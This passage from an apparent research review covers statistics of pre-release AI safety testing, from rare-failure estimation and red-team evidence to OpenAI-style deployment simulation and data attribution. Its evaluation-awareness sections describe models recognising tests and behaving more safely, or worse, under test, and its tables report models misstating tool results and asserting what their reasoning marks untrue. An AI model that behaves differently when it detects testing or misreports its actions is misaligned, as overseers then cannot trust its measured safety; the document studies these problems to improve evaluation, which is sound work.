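The rule of three gives a limit but doesn't say how much more confident a developer should be after the test. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. In one, the model is unsafe and fails at a rate *p*ᵤ. In the other, it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate *p*ₛ. For a clean result on *n* prompts, the ratio is

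$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The developer multiplies the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this number. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth, and a ratio of 1 leaves them where they were. The table gives the effect of two results on 520 prompts, converted from Kaur's figures into changes in the odds. It assumes that the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one:

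| Result on 520 prompts | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 times | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | Odds divided by 13.7 | Divided by 1.3 | Divided by 1.03 | Divided by 1.003 |
| One failure | Odds divided by 6.8 | Multiplied by 1.5 | Multiplied by 1.9 | Multiplied by 2.0 |

For common failures, a clean result is strong evidence. An unsafe model that fails once in 100 times should fail about five times in this test, so it is unlikely to pass without a failure. Even a result with one failure favours the acceptable model, which should fail two or three times.

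When failures are rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because unsafe and acceptable models would both nearly always pass. A developer who thought the model was as likely to be unsafe as acceptable would lower the estimated probability that it is unsafe from 50% to about 49.9%. One failure would roughly double the odds that the model is unsafe.

If the developer compared the model with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, they would need only about half as many prompts for the same evidence. A 520-prompt test would still be far too small for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts.

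Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. Kaur claims no new mathematics. The core result is a special case of older statistics, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The paper's status matters little for the formulas, which readers can check with a calculator, but it matters more for Kaur's audit of eight test sets, which assumes failure rates instead of measuring them. The audit also compares tests with different purposes, including one that measures how often models refuse harmless requests.

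How much evidence a developer needs before release depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The developer should then release it only after the odds that it is unsafe have fallen to 1 to 100. A clean result on 915 prompts would be enough for a failure that occurs once in 100 prompts, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 would require 92,097 prompts.

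### When a red team finds nothing

Red-teaming can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed set of prompts, but only if the team succeeds more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign finds the harm in an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports the harm in an acceptable one. After *n* independent campaigns that find nothing, the developer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

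$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur compares two imaginary red teams. The first succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. Getting equally strong evidence about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 times would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. The second team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of acceptable ones too, perhaps because its grader counts trivial lapses. Five failed campaigns by this team divide the odds by only 7.6, which is weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the first team.

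Both teams have the same attack success rate against unsafe models, so a developer can't use that rate to decide which of them to trust. The developer needs to run the same campaign against both a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault, and an acceptable model. The four companies that attacked GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. That result means much more if the same companies usually find such a jailbreak in a model known to have one.

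Testers can also easily overstate the number of trials. If a tester sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on the last answer, the prompts are not independent and together count as one trial. A second trial would require a new tester, or at least a fresh start, with no knowledge of the first attempt.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test that takes one response to each prompt can miss failures, because models' responses are usually partly random. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 responses to each prompt and found some failures in every model it tested. It concludes that three or fewer responses per prompt can't show that a model is free of failures.

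In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five fairly small open models. When Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gave only its most probable response, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced something harmful at least once. For a small version of Olmo 3, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

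Some of these failures may be the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this grader is more accurate than that, unless it makes more mistakes on other models' responses. Still, the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that models occasionally fail on many prompts that appear safe.

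These small probabilities can help predict failures that the developer hasn't yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimated for each prompt the probability that it would produce a particular unwanted output. They then looked at how the highest probability increased with the number of prompts. If *p*(*n*) is the probability that about one prompt in *n* exceeds, their method assumes that for large *n*

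$$-\ln(-\ln p(n)) \approx a + b \ln n$$

The method fits a straight line to the ten worst prompts in the test to find *a* and *b*, then extends the line. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 fails 1% of the time. The line predicts that the worst of 10,000 will fail about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. A developer could therefore predict a serious jailbreak without having found it.

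Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of prompts can predict the worst result from a much larger set, using prompts about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

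A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be good enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed sentence. That probability is easy to calculate, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that counted any response containing a key word as a failure, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

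The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, but attackers may deliberately write prompts that don't. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. A developer that tests 1,000 prompts and expects ten million conversations a day would have to extrapolate by a factor of 10,000 to cover the first day.

### Making rare failures easier to count

Several papers from 2026 instead estimate the probability of a rare event directly. Ordinary sampling is impractical for very rare events, since a developer would need around 100 billion responses to estimate a probability of one in a billion to within about 10%.

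Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal representations so that it misbehaves more often, collect responses from this altered copy, and correct for the alteration. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model writes response *x*, *Q*(*x*) the probability that the altered copy does, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* responses is

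$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

If the altered copy of the model is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling, and 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

The researchers also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. The lower figure is far too small to check by ordinary sampling, so the size of the increase is uncertain. They did confirm that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers after fewer attempts. A developer who tests only one wording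 can therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered copy of the model by changing its weights. They tested this on 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their main test, the method took on average over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, including the computing used for training. After training, 128 responses were usually enough to estimate an event's probability to within a factor of about 15.

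These results are impressive, but the events were very simple. Most were a particular word appearing in a short continuation, chosen because the researchers could calculate the true probability independently. The models were also small: the smallest GPT-2 and a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion weights. When the event required three words in any order, the saving was at most a factor of 11, and for the less rare combinations the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling. An agent that deletes a database has to take several steps, so the three-word result may be closer to what a developer would see in practice.

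Importance sampling can also give a falsely reassuring answer. If the original model can fail in two ways and the altered copy almost always fails in only one of them, repeated estimates may agree closely while missing most of the risk. Yang and colleagues warn that the responses they collect can't prove that the copy covers every important way to fail.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) use a different method, called splitting, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. It divides the route to a rare event into stages that are each more likely. The program keeps the internal states that come closest to the event, generates variations on them and repeats the process. If one state in ten gets through each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion.

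Parulekar and Liu tested the new method on very small models, estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some existing methods often gave an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for proof of safety. The new method was usually more accurate when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate did better. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could cause severe harm should probably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

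All of these methods require someone to define the failure first. Statisticians can estimate the chance of meeting an entirely new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 3,000 sessions contain 12 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the next session has roughly a 0.4% chance of containing a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid no matter when the developer stops testing. The paper checks the bound in simulations that draw on 4,961 recorded sessions, where the true chance is known. The bound does not measure how harmful new kinds of failure are.

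### Related prompts, grader mistakes and different requests

The rule of three assumes independent trials, a reliable grader and prompts that resemble real use. Actual tests depart from all of these assumptions.

Test prompts often come in families, such as ten wordings of the same request. If a model handles one wording well, it will probably handle the others well too, so ten prompts give less information than ten unrelated ones. For families of *m* prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

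$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If each family has ten prompts and the correlation within families is 0.1, a test of 520 prompts gives only about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.6% to about 1.1%, or to about 2% with 25 prompts per family. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly.

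Repeated responses to one prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2, an older model, on 328 prompts and took five responses to each, or 1,640 in all. It reported that 4 of the prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that because Anthropic counted failing prompts rather than failing responses, nobody can calculate the share of harmful responses from those figures, although that share is closer to what users experience.

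Failures in real use aren't independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures by multiplying the misbehaviour rate by the number of requests, which it calls a first approximation. An average of 100 failures a day could mean 100 every day, or none for weeks and then thousands after somebody publishes a jailbreak. The second pattern is harder to detect in a short test or trial.

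A clean result means only that the grader flagged no failures. If the grader misses half of all failures, a clean test of 520 prompts gives a bound of about 1.2% instead of 0.6%. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, the test gives no bound on that kind. The result also depends on the definition of failure. The paper on stress testing uses three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful responses, while the broadest also counts other failures to refuse and gibberish, so a model can have a clean result under the narrowest but not the broadest.

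The developer also has to settle the grader's instructions before the test. If it sees one failure, decides that the case doesn't really count, and changes the instructions, the result is no longer clean in the sense the formula requires. Correcting a real grading mistake is reasonable, but the developer should then apply the new instructions to every response, including those that passed.

A clean result puts an upper limit on the misbehaviour rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular test set with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. A test of harmful requests should differ from ordinary use, so this isn't necessarily a defect, and the difference may make the test harder. But applying the result to real conversations requires evidence that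 they resemble the test, and prompts from real use are one way to get that evidence.

### How much testing would be enough

If all of these assumptions held, the required number of trials would be easy to calculate. The table combines two of Kaur's standards with a service that has ten million conversations a day. The last column again compares an unsafe model with one that fails half as often:

| Misbehaviour rate | Failures per day | Clean trials for a 95% upper bound at this rate | Clean trials to divide the odds by 100 |
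|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

A large developer could probably run 300,000 automated trials. If all were clean, they would suggest a failure rate below one in 100,000 conversations, but for severe harms even that rate is far too high. A service with 10 million conversations a day would need about 30 million clean trials, or three days' worth of conversations, to show that a failure happens less than once a day. Showing that it happens less than once a year would take about 11 billion, or three years' worth, which no developer can run before release by ordinary sampling.

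A limited release needs as many conversations as a pre-release test to show that a failure is rare. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day, a trial with 1% of the traffic would reach 300,000 in three days. But if the failure occurred once in 100,000 conversations, about three real users would encounter it during the trial.

Rare-event estimation is more promising, but researchers need to show that it works on large models and realistic harms. They could train a large model to perform a harmless stand-in for a dangerous action about once in 100,000 runs. Ten million ordinary runs would produce about 100 cases, enough to measure the true rate to within roughly 10%. Other researchers who didn't know that rate could then try to estimate it from a few thousand runs. If they succeeded across several kinds of failure, including failures that take many steps, developers would have good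 reason to trust the methods for somewhat rarer events.

Red teams could undergo a similar trial, in which each would attack several models without knowing which had a planted fault. With the success rates in Kaur's example, three independent campaigns that found nothing would divide the odds that a model has a fault by more than 700. The real figure would be lower, because a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one and a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

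When even one failure would be unacceptable, the developer needs protection that doesn't depend on estimating a tiny probability. For example, an assistant without permission to delete a company's archive can't delete it, however often it tries. The developer still has to test whether the permissions work, but this is often a smaller and better-defined task than testing everything the model might do.

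## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

A test can have as many prompts as the formulas require and still give misleading results. Its prompts may differ from what users write, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. More realistic prompts reduce the mismatch, but they don't help much if the model can detect the test from something else.

### What standard tests leave out

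Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour after release an "evaluation gap". Part of the gap arises because many tests are multiple-choice, and a model can sometimes pick the right option by a shortcut that wouldn't work on a user's open question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between question formats. A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because they can't tell from results in one format how large the difference will be.

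Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. They give no rate, so this shows that strong test scores don't rule out such responses in use, but not how common they are.

A study of models trained to sound friendly provides better evidence. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer style while keeping the content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

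The paper's summary says that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. Most of its averages are lower than that, so the top of the range probably comes from particular models and tasks:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
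| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

Three common tests revealed almost none of the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often. To check whether any kind of fine-tuning would have caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so the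 warmth probably caused the extra errors. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average difference in error rate from 7.4 points to 7.0.

Bengio and colleagues infer from this study that some harms appear only after release. That goes a little too far, because Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors in a laboratory, using public question sets. They say the size of the effect is uncertain in real products, where messages that combine sadness with a factual question may be rare. The study is better evidence that a developer can choose the wrong tests, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o.

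Even the reassuring result on refusals may depend on the test. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that training for warmth makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A model can keep refusing direct harmful requests while becoming easier to jailbreak.

Testing the warm models with sad users would have revealed the fault. The main reason to build tests from real conversations is that these conversations include cases testers may not think of, such as sad users.

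### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, announced that the company had started doing this before releases. In deployment simulation, the developer replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

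1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind, count the responses it flags, and use their share as the forecast.
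5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the grader flags *K* of *N* responses, the forecast is

$$\frac{K + \frac{1}{2}}{N + 1}$$

The added half keeps the forecast from being exactly zero. With no flags in 200,000 responses, for example, it is 0.25 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues mostly measure the error as a ratio:

$$\max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

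A forecast of half the real rate and a forecast of twice the real rate both have an error of 2.

The simulation covers only one response, because the user in an old conversation can't react to what the new model writes. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers, who work at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, involving four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content, hate, invented facts and false claims about using a tool. All the conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The sample left out business customers, the Codex coding tool and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts describe only part of what the models do.

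### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts from past conversations. Williams and colleagues checked which method better predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next model. Of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). With so few cases, the size of the difference is uncertain.

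The difficult prompts failed to predict the change in six cases, three of which concerned extremism. All four models had passed the extremism prompts, so the test could not show a change. In real use, the rate of extremism failures rose from 0.1 per 100,000 responses to 2.0, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. When Williams and colleagues included cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

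The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of a model and a kind of misbehaviour. But a developer could get a high correlation just by assuming that rates will stay the same from one model to the next, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of GPT-5.2, the model before it.

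Before they saw the results, Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat that simple assumption. It did not do so overall. They scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the real count, *K* flagged responses out of *N*:

$$-\frac{K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

A lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds, about what tossing a coin would give, and its average score was slightly worse. These six kinds show how uneven the forecasts were:

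| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
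| Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast in the table correctly predicted that a serious problem would triple. The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A developer relying on it would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it became more common.

The overall result depends heavily on a few common kinds of behaviour. The simulation would have had the better average if Williams and colleagues had left out the false statements in the fifth row, but it would have lost by much more if they had left out tool results, where it did well. One release is not enough to show which method is better.

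The simulation did better for kinds whose rate changed more. It was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is an advantage, since developers test a new model mainly to find out what has changed. But they don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation only for those.

OpenAI publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The figures above come from the April forecasts. The March forecasts scored better on average than the difficult prompts, but chance could easily explain the margin (p = 0.13). In the final analysis the margin was just significant (p = 0.047), but by then the researchers had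 seen the results and corrected a mistake in the comparison, so they don't treat that figure as confirmation.

The researchers know of only one important new kind of misbehaviour in these releases, GPT-5.1's misuse of the browser as a calculator. When they later ran their automatic search on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. But finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the search would find a rare or subtle one.

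### Why tools are hard to replay

Williams and colleagues traced the errors by having GPT-5.4 respond again to its own users' conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated surroundings. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. If the surroundings had been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21.

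The researchers had produced the responses with different software from the software that serves real users, and they suspect this was the cause. They have since corrected it. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better.

Models that use tools are harder to test realistically. A coding assistant asked to repair a program reads files, runs commands and changes things, and each result depends on what is on the computer at that moment. A long task can involve hundreds of steps. The developer usually can't restore every file and service to its earlier state to repeat the task in a test. It also can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might leak or delete data.

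OpenAI addresses this by having another model simulate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by the company's own staff. The simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and network services that it could read but not change. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

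That is a large improvement, though GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the result, and a stronger judge might notice more. A continuation can also look realistic and still differ from what would have happened. It is more telling that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates when it repeated its own tasks with simulated tools instead of real ones.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

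Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators had offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they wrote. The researchers had each of three models respond to 100,000 of these conversations.

Predictions based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases. This is better than chance, but an outsider who relied on them to choose the safer model would be wrong more than a third of the time. In a companion post, OpenAI calls the predictions "surprisingly accurate".

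Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which some graders need to tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1 for misbehaviour involving deception or similar faults, though the difference could be due to chance.

An outside group with access to a model could already roughly estimate how common each fault is, or compare models from several companies on the same conversations. Comparisons between companies need more checking, because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's products and may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others. It also contains ordinary chat, so it provides little evidence about assistants that carry out long tasks with tools.

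### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they use several signs of it. Williams and colleagues compared three in GPT-5.2. Their ordinary tests included examinations in mathematics and coding as well as tests of whether a model schemes or cheats:

| Sign | Real conversations | Ordinary tests |
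|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that someone is testing its behaviour | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8%, in tests of scheming and cheating |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The first row measures the ability to tell a test from real use when asked. The copy knew it had to choose between the two, and it mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. A model with this ability may never consider the question while working. The other two rows come closer to measuring whether it does, but they miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

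Some researchers therefore train a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal representations, to distinguish tests from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for one open model. Given two texts, one about testing and one not, the probe would give the higher score to the one about testing about 81% of the time. But a probe may respond to the subject of testing, or to some other feature of the text, even when the model has not recognised a test.

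Training can change how often a model writes about being in a test. Feng and colleagues found that Olmo 3 did this at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, but much more often after reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't assume that a new version will treat a test as ordinary use just because the previous version did.

Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem because real people wrote them for their own purposes. For all three signs, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. This is probably the method's clearest success, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the forecasts were.

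### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise tests affects the results only if it changes how the model behaves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on whether this happens as mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from studies that measure different things.

The simplest experiment is to tell the model. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Before each request they placed one of several notices, and a grader that could not see the notice decided whether the model had refused. The table gives the average change from a version with no notice:

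| Notice | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 points | +0.4 |
| The company's safety team reviews the logs | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| This is a formal safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

Telling the models that they were being formally tested made them refuse harmful requests more often in all 24 combinations of model and language. The average rise was 10.6 points in English and 14.4 in the Indian languages. Including such a notice in a test could therefore make these models look considerably safer than they are.

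However, few developers announce their tests so plainly. A notice about safety may also work like an instruction to be careful, so part of the rise in refusals may have nothing to do with whether the model believes it is being tested. Refusals rose even with the second notice, which never mentioned a test. All four models were of moderate size, and none reasoned before answering.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that models tend to behave more safely when they write, unprompted, that they are being tested. This correlation could arise because the most blatantly harmful requests both look like tests and provoke refusals. But in one model, Kimi K2.5, they found that writing this itself raised the refusal rate on a safety test.

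Feng and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the open model QwQ-32B, where written recognition of a test explained only 4–10% of an associated change in refusals. Evaluation awareness may still be harmful, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The internal signals for recognition and refusal also partly overlap in QwQ-32B, which makes it hard to tell how far one causes the other. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also mentions models that scored as safer after training on documents about how tests work, even though they never wrote that they were being tested.

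These results are less contradictory than they appear, because a clear statement that a test is under way can change how a model behaves, while the model's own remark about a test may be more a symptom than a cause. Developers should therefore not take the absence of such remarks as proof that a test is sound, and they can't correct a score by discarding the responses that contain them.

Most of these studies measure refusals, where recognising a test makes a model look safer. Tests of dangerous ability could lead a developer to underestimate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did worse in tests than elsewhere, but the refusal studies provide little evidence of how often that happens.

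### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from forecasts that a developer publishes before release and outsiders check afterwards. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.4, but it replaced its forecasts after the release, and its own researchers checked them.

For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer would publish a rate, the grader's instructions and the dates when the count will take place. It needs to fix the dates in advance because rates change even when the model stays the same, so a developer that chose the weeks afterwards could choose flattering ones. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation in rates while one model was in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI edits its system prompts.

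Outsiders would then draw a random sample of real conversations and run the graders on it. To protect users' privacy, they could do this on the developer's computers and take away only the counts. They should also check some labels by hand, because a faulty grader would make both the forecast and the result wrong in the same way.

The forecasts should be compared with the previous model's rates to see which are closer to the new model's actual rates. If the 20 kinds of misbehaviour were independent, a forecasting method no better than the old rates would still come closer on at least 15 of them about 2% of the time. But a model that becomes more careful will usually improve on several at once, so it would take several releases to be sure that the method is better. Those releases should include some large changes, such as new tools, because the old rates are hardest to beat when little has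 changed.

The same exercise could show whether tests mispredict behaviour mainly because the model recognises them or because their prompts are unrealistic. Before release, the developer would run its ordinary test prompts, a set of real requests in their original form, and the same requests in a form that the model recognises as a test. If recognition is the main problem, the recognisable version of the real requests would predict too little misbehaviour. If unrealistic prompts are the main problem, both versions of the real requests would come close to the rates of misbehaviour after release, and only the ordinary tests would be inaccurate.

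## Whether an error can be traced to the data that caused it

When a test or a user reveals an error, a developer who wants to correct the training data must first find the examples that caused it. To identify these examples, data attribution researchers ask how the model's behaviour would change if the developer removed a given example and retrained the model.

The direct way to find out is to do it. If *f*(θ) measures the behaviour of a model with weights θ, and θ₋ᵢ are the weights after training without example *i*, the effect of that example is

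$$f(\theta) - f(\theta_{-i})$$

Retraining a model hundreds of thousands of times, leaving out a different example each time, is too expensive. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that chance in training affects even these exact comparisons, so leaving out one example may change the model less than repeating the training on the same data.

Removing examples one at a time can also mislead. If many web pages give the same wrong dose, each one appears not to matter when it is removed, because the model can still learn the error from the others. In practice, researchers estimate each example's influence on the behaviour without retraining, change a large group of the top-ranked examples, and retrain once to see whether the behaviour changes.

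### How researchers rank the examples

Influence functions come from statistics. Instead of deleting an example *z*, imagine giving it slightly more weight in training. The rate at which the behaviour then changes is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

*L* is the loss on the example. Its gradient ∇*L* has one number per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The minus sign is there because training pushes the weights in the opposite direction. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how steeply the total loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse converts the push into how far the weights would move before the gradients from the other examples balanced it. ∇*f* is how much the behaviour changes with each weight.

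Suppose a model has a single parameter, and ∇*L* is −3, *H* is 4 and ∇*f* is 2. The score is then −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5, so giving this example more weight would strengthen the behaviour. Deleting one of *N* examples reduces its weight by 1/*N*, so *f* is predicted to fall by 1.5/*N*.

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function, and that the effect of slightly changing a training example's weight predicts the effect of deleting the example. Neither assumption is quite true of a language model. Researchers also have to approximate the Hessian, because for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have 49 billion billion entries.

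Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. An example gets a high score if training on it would move the weights in the same direction as training on the unwanted behaviour. This takes less compute, but the score doesn't reflect how strongly the other training examples would counteract that change.

Other researchers compare activations, the numbers that make up a model's internal representations. They assume that a behaviour corresponds to a roughly constant direction in those numbers and look for training examples whose activations point in that direction. A developer can also have another model read every training example and judge how strongly each one displays the behaviour. This method requires no access to the weights, but it assumes that the examples that cause a behaviour also display it.

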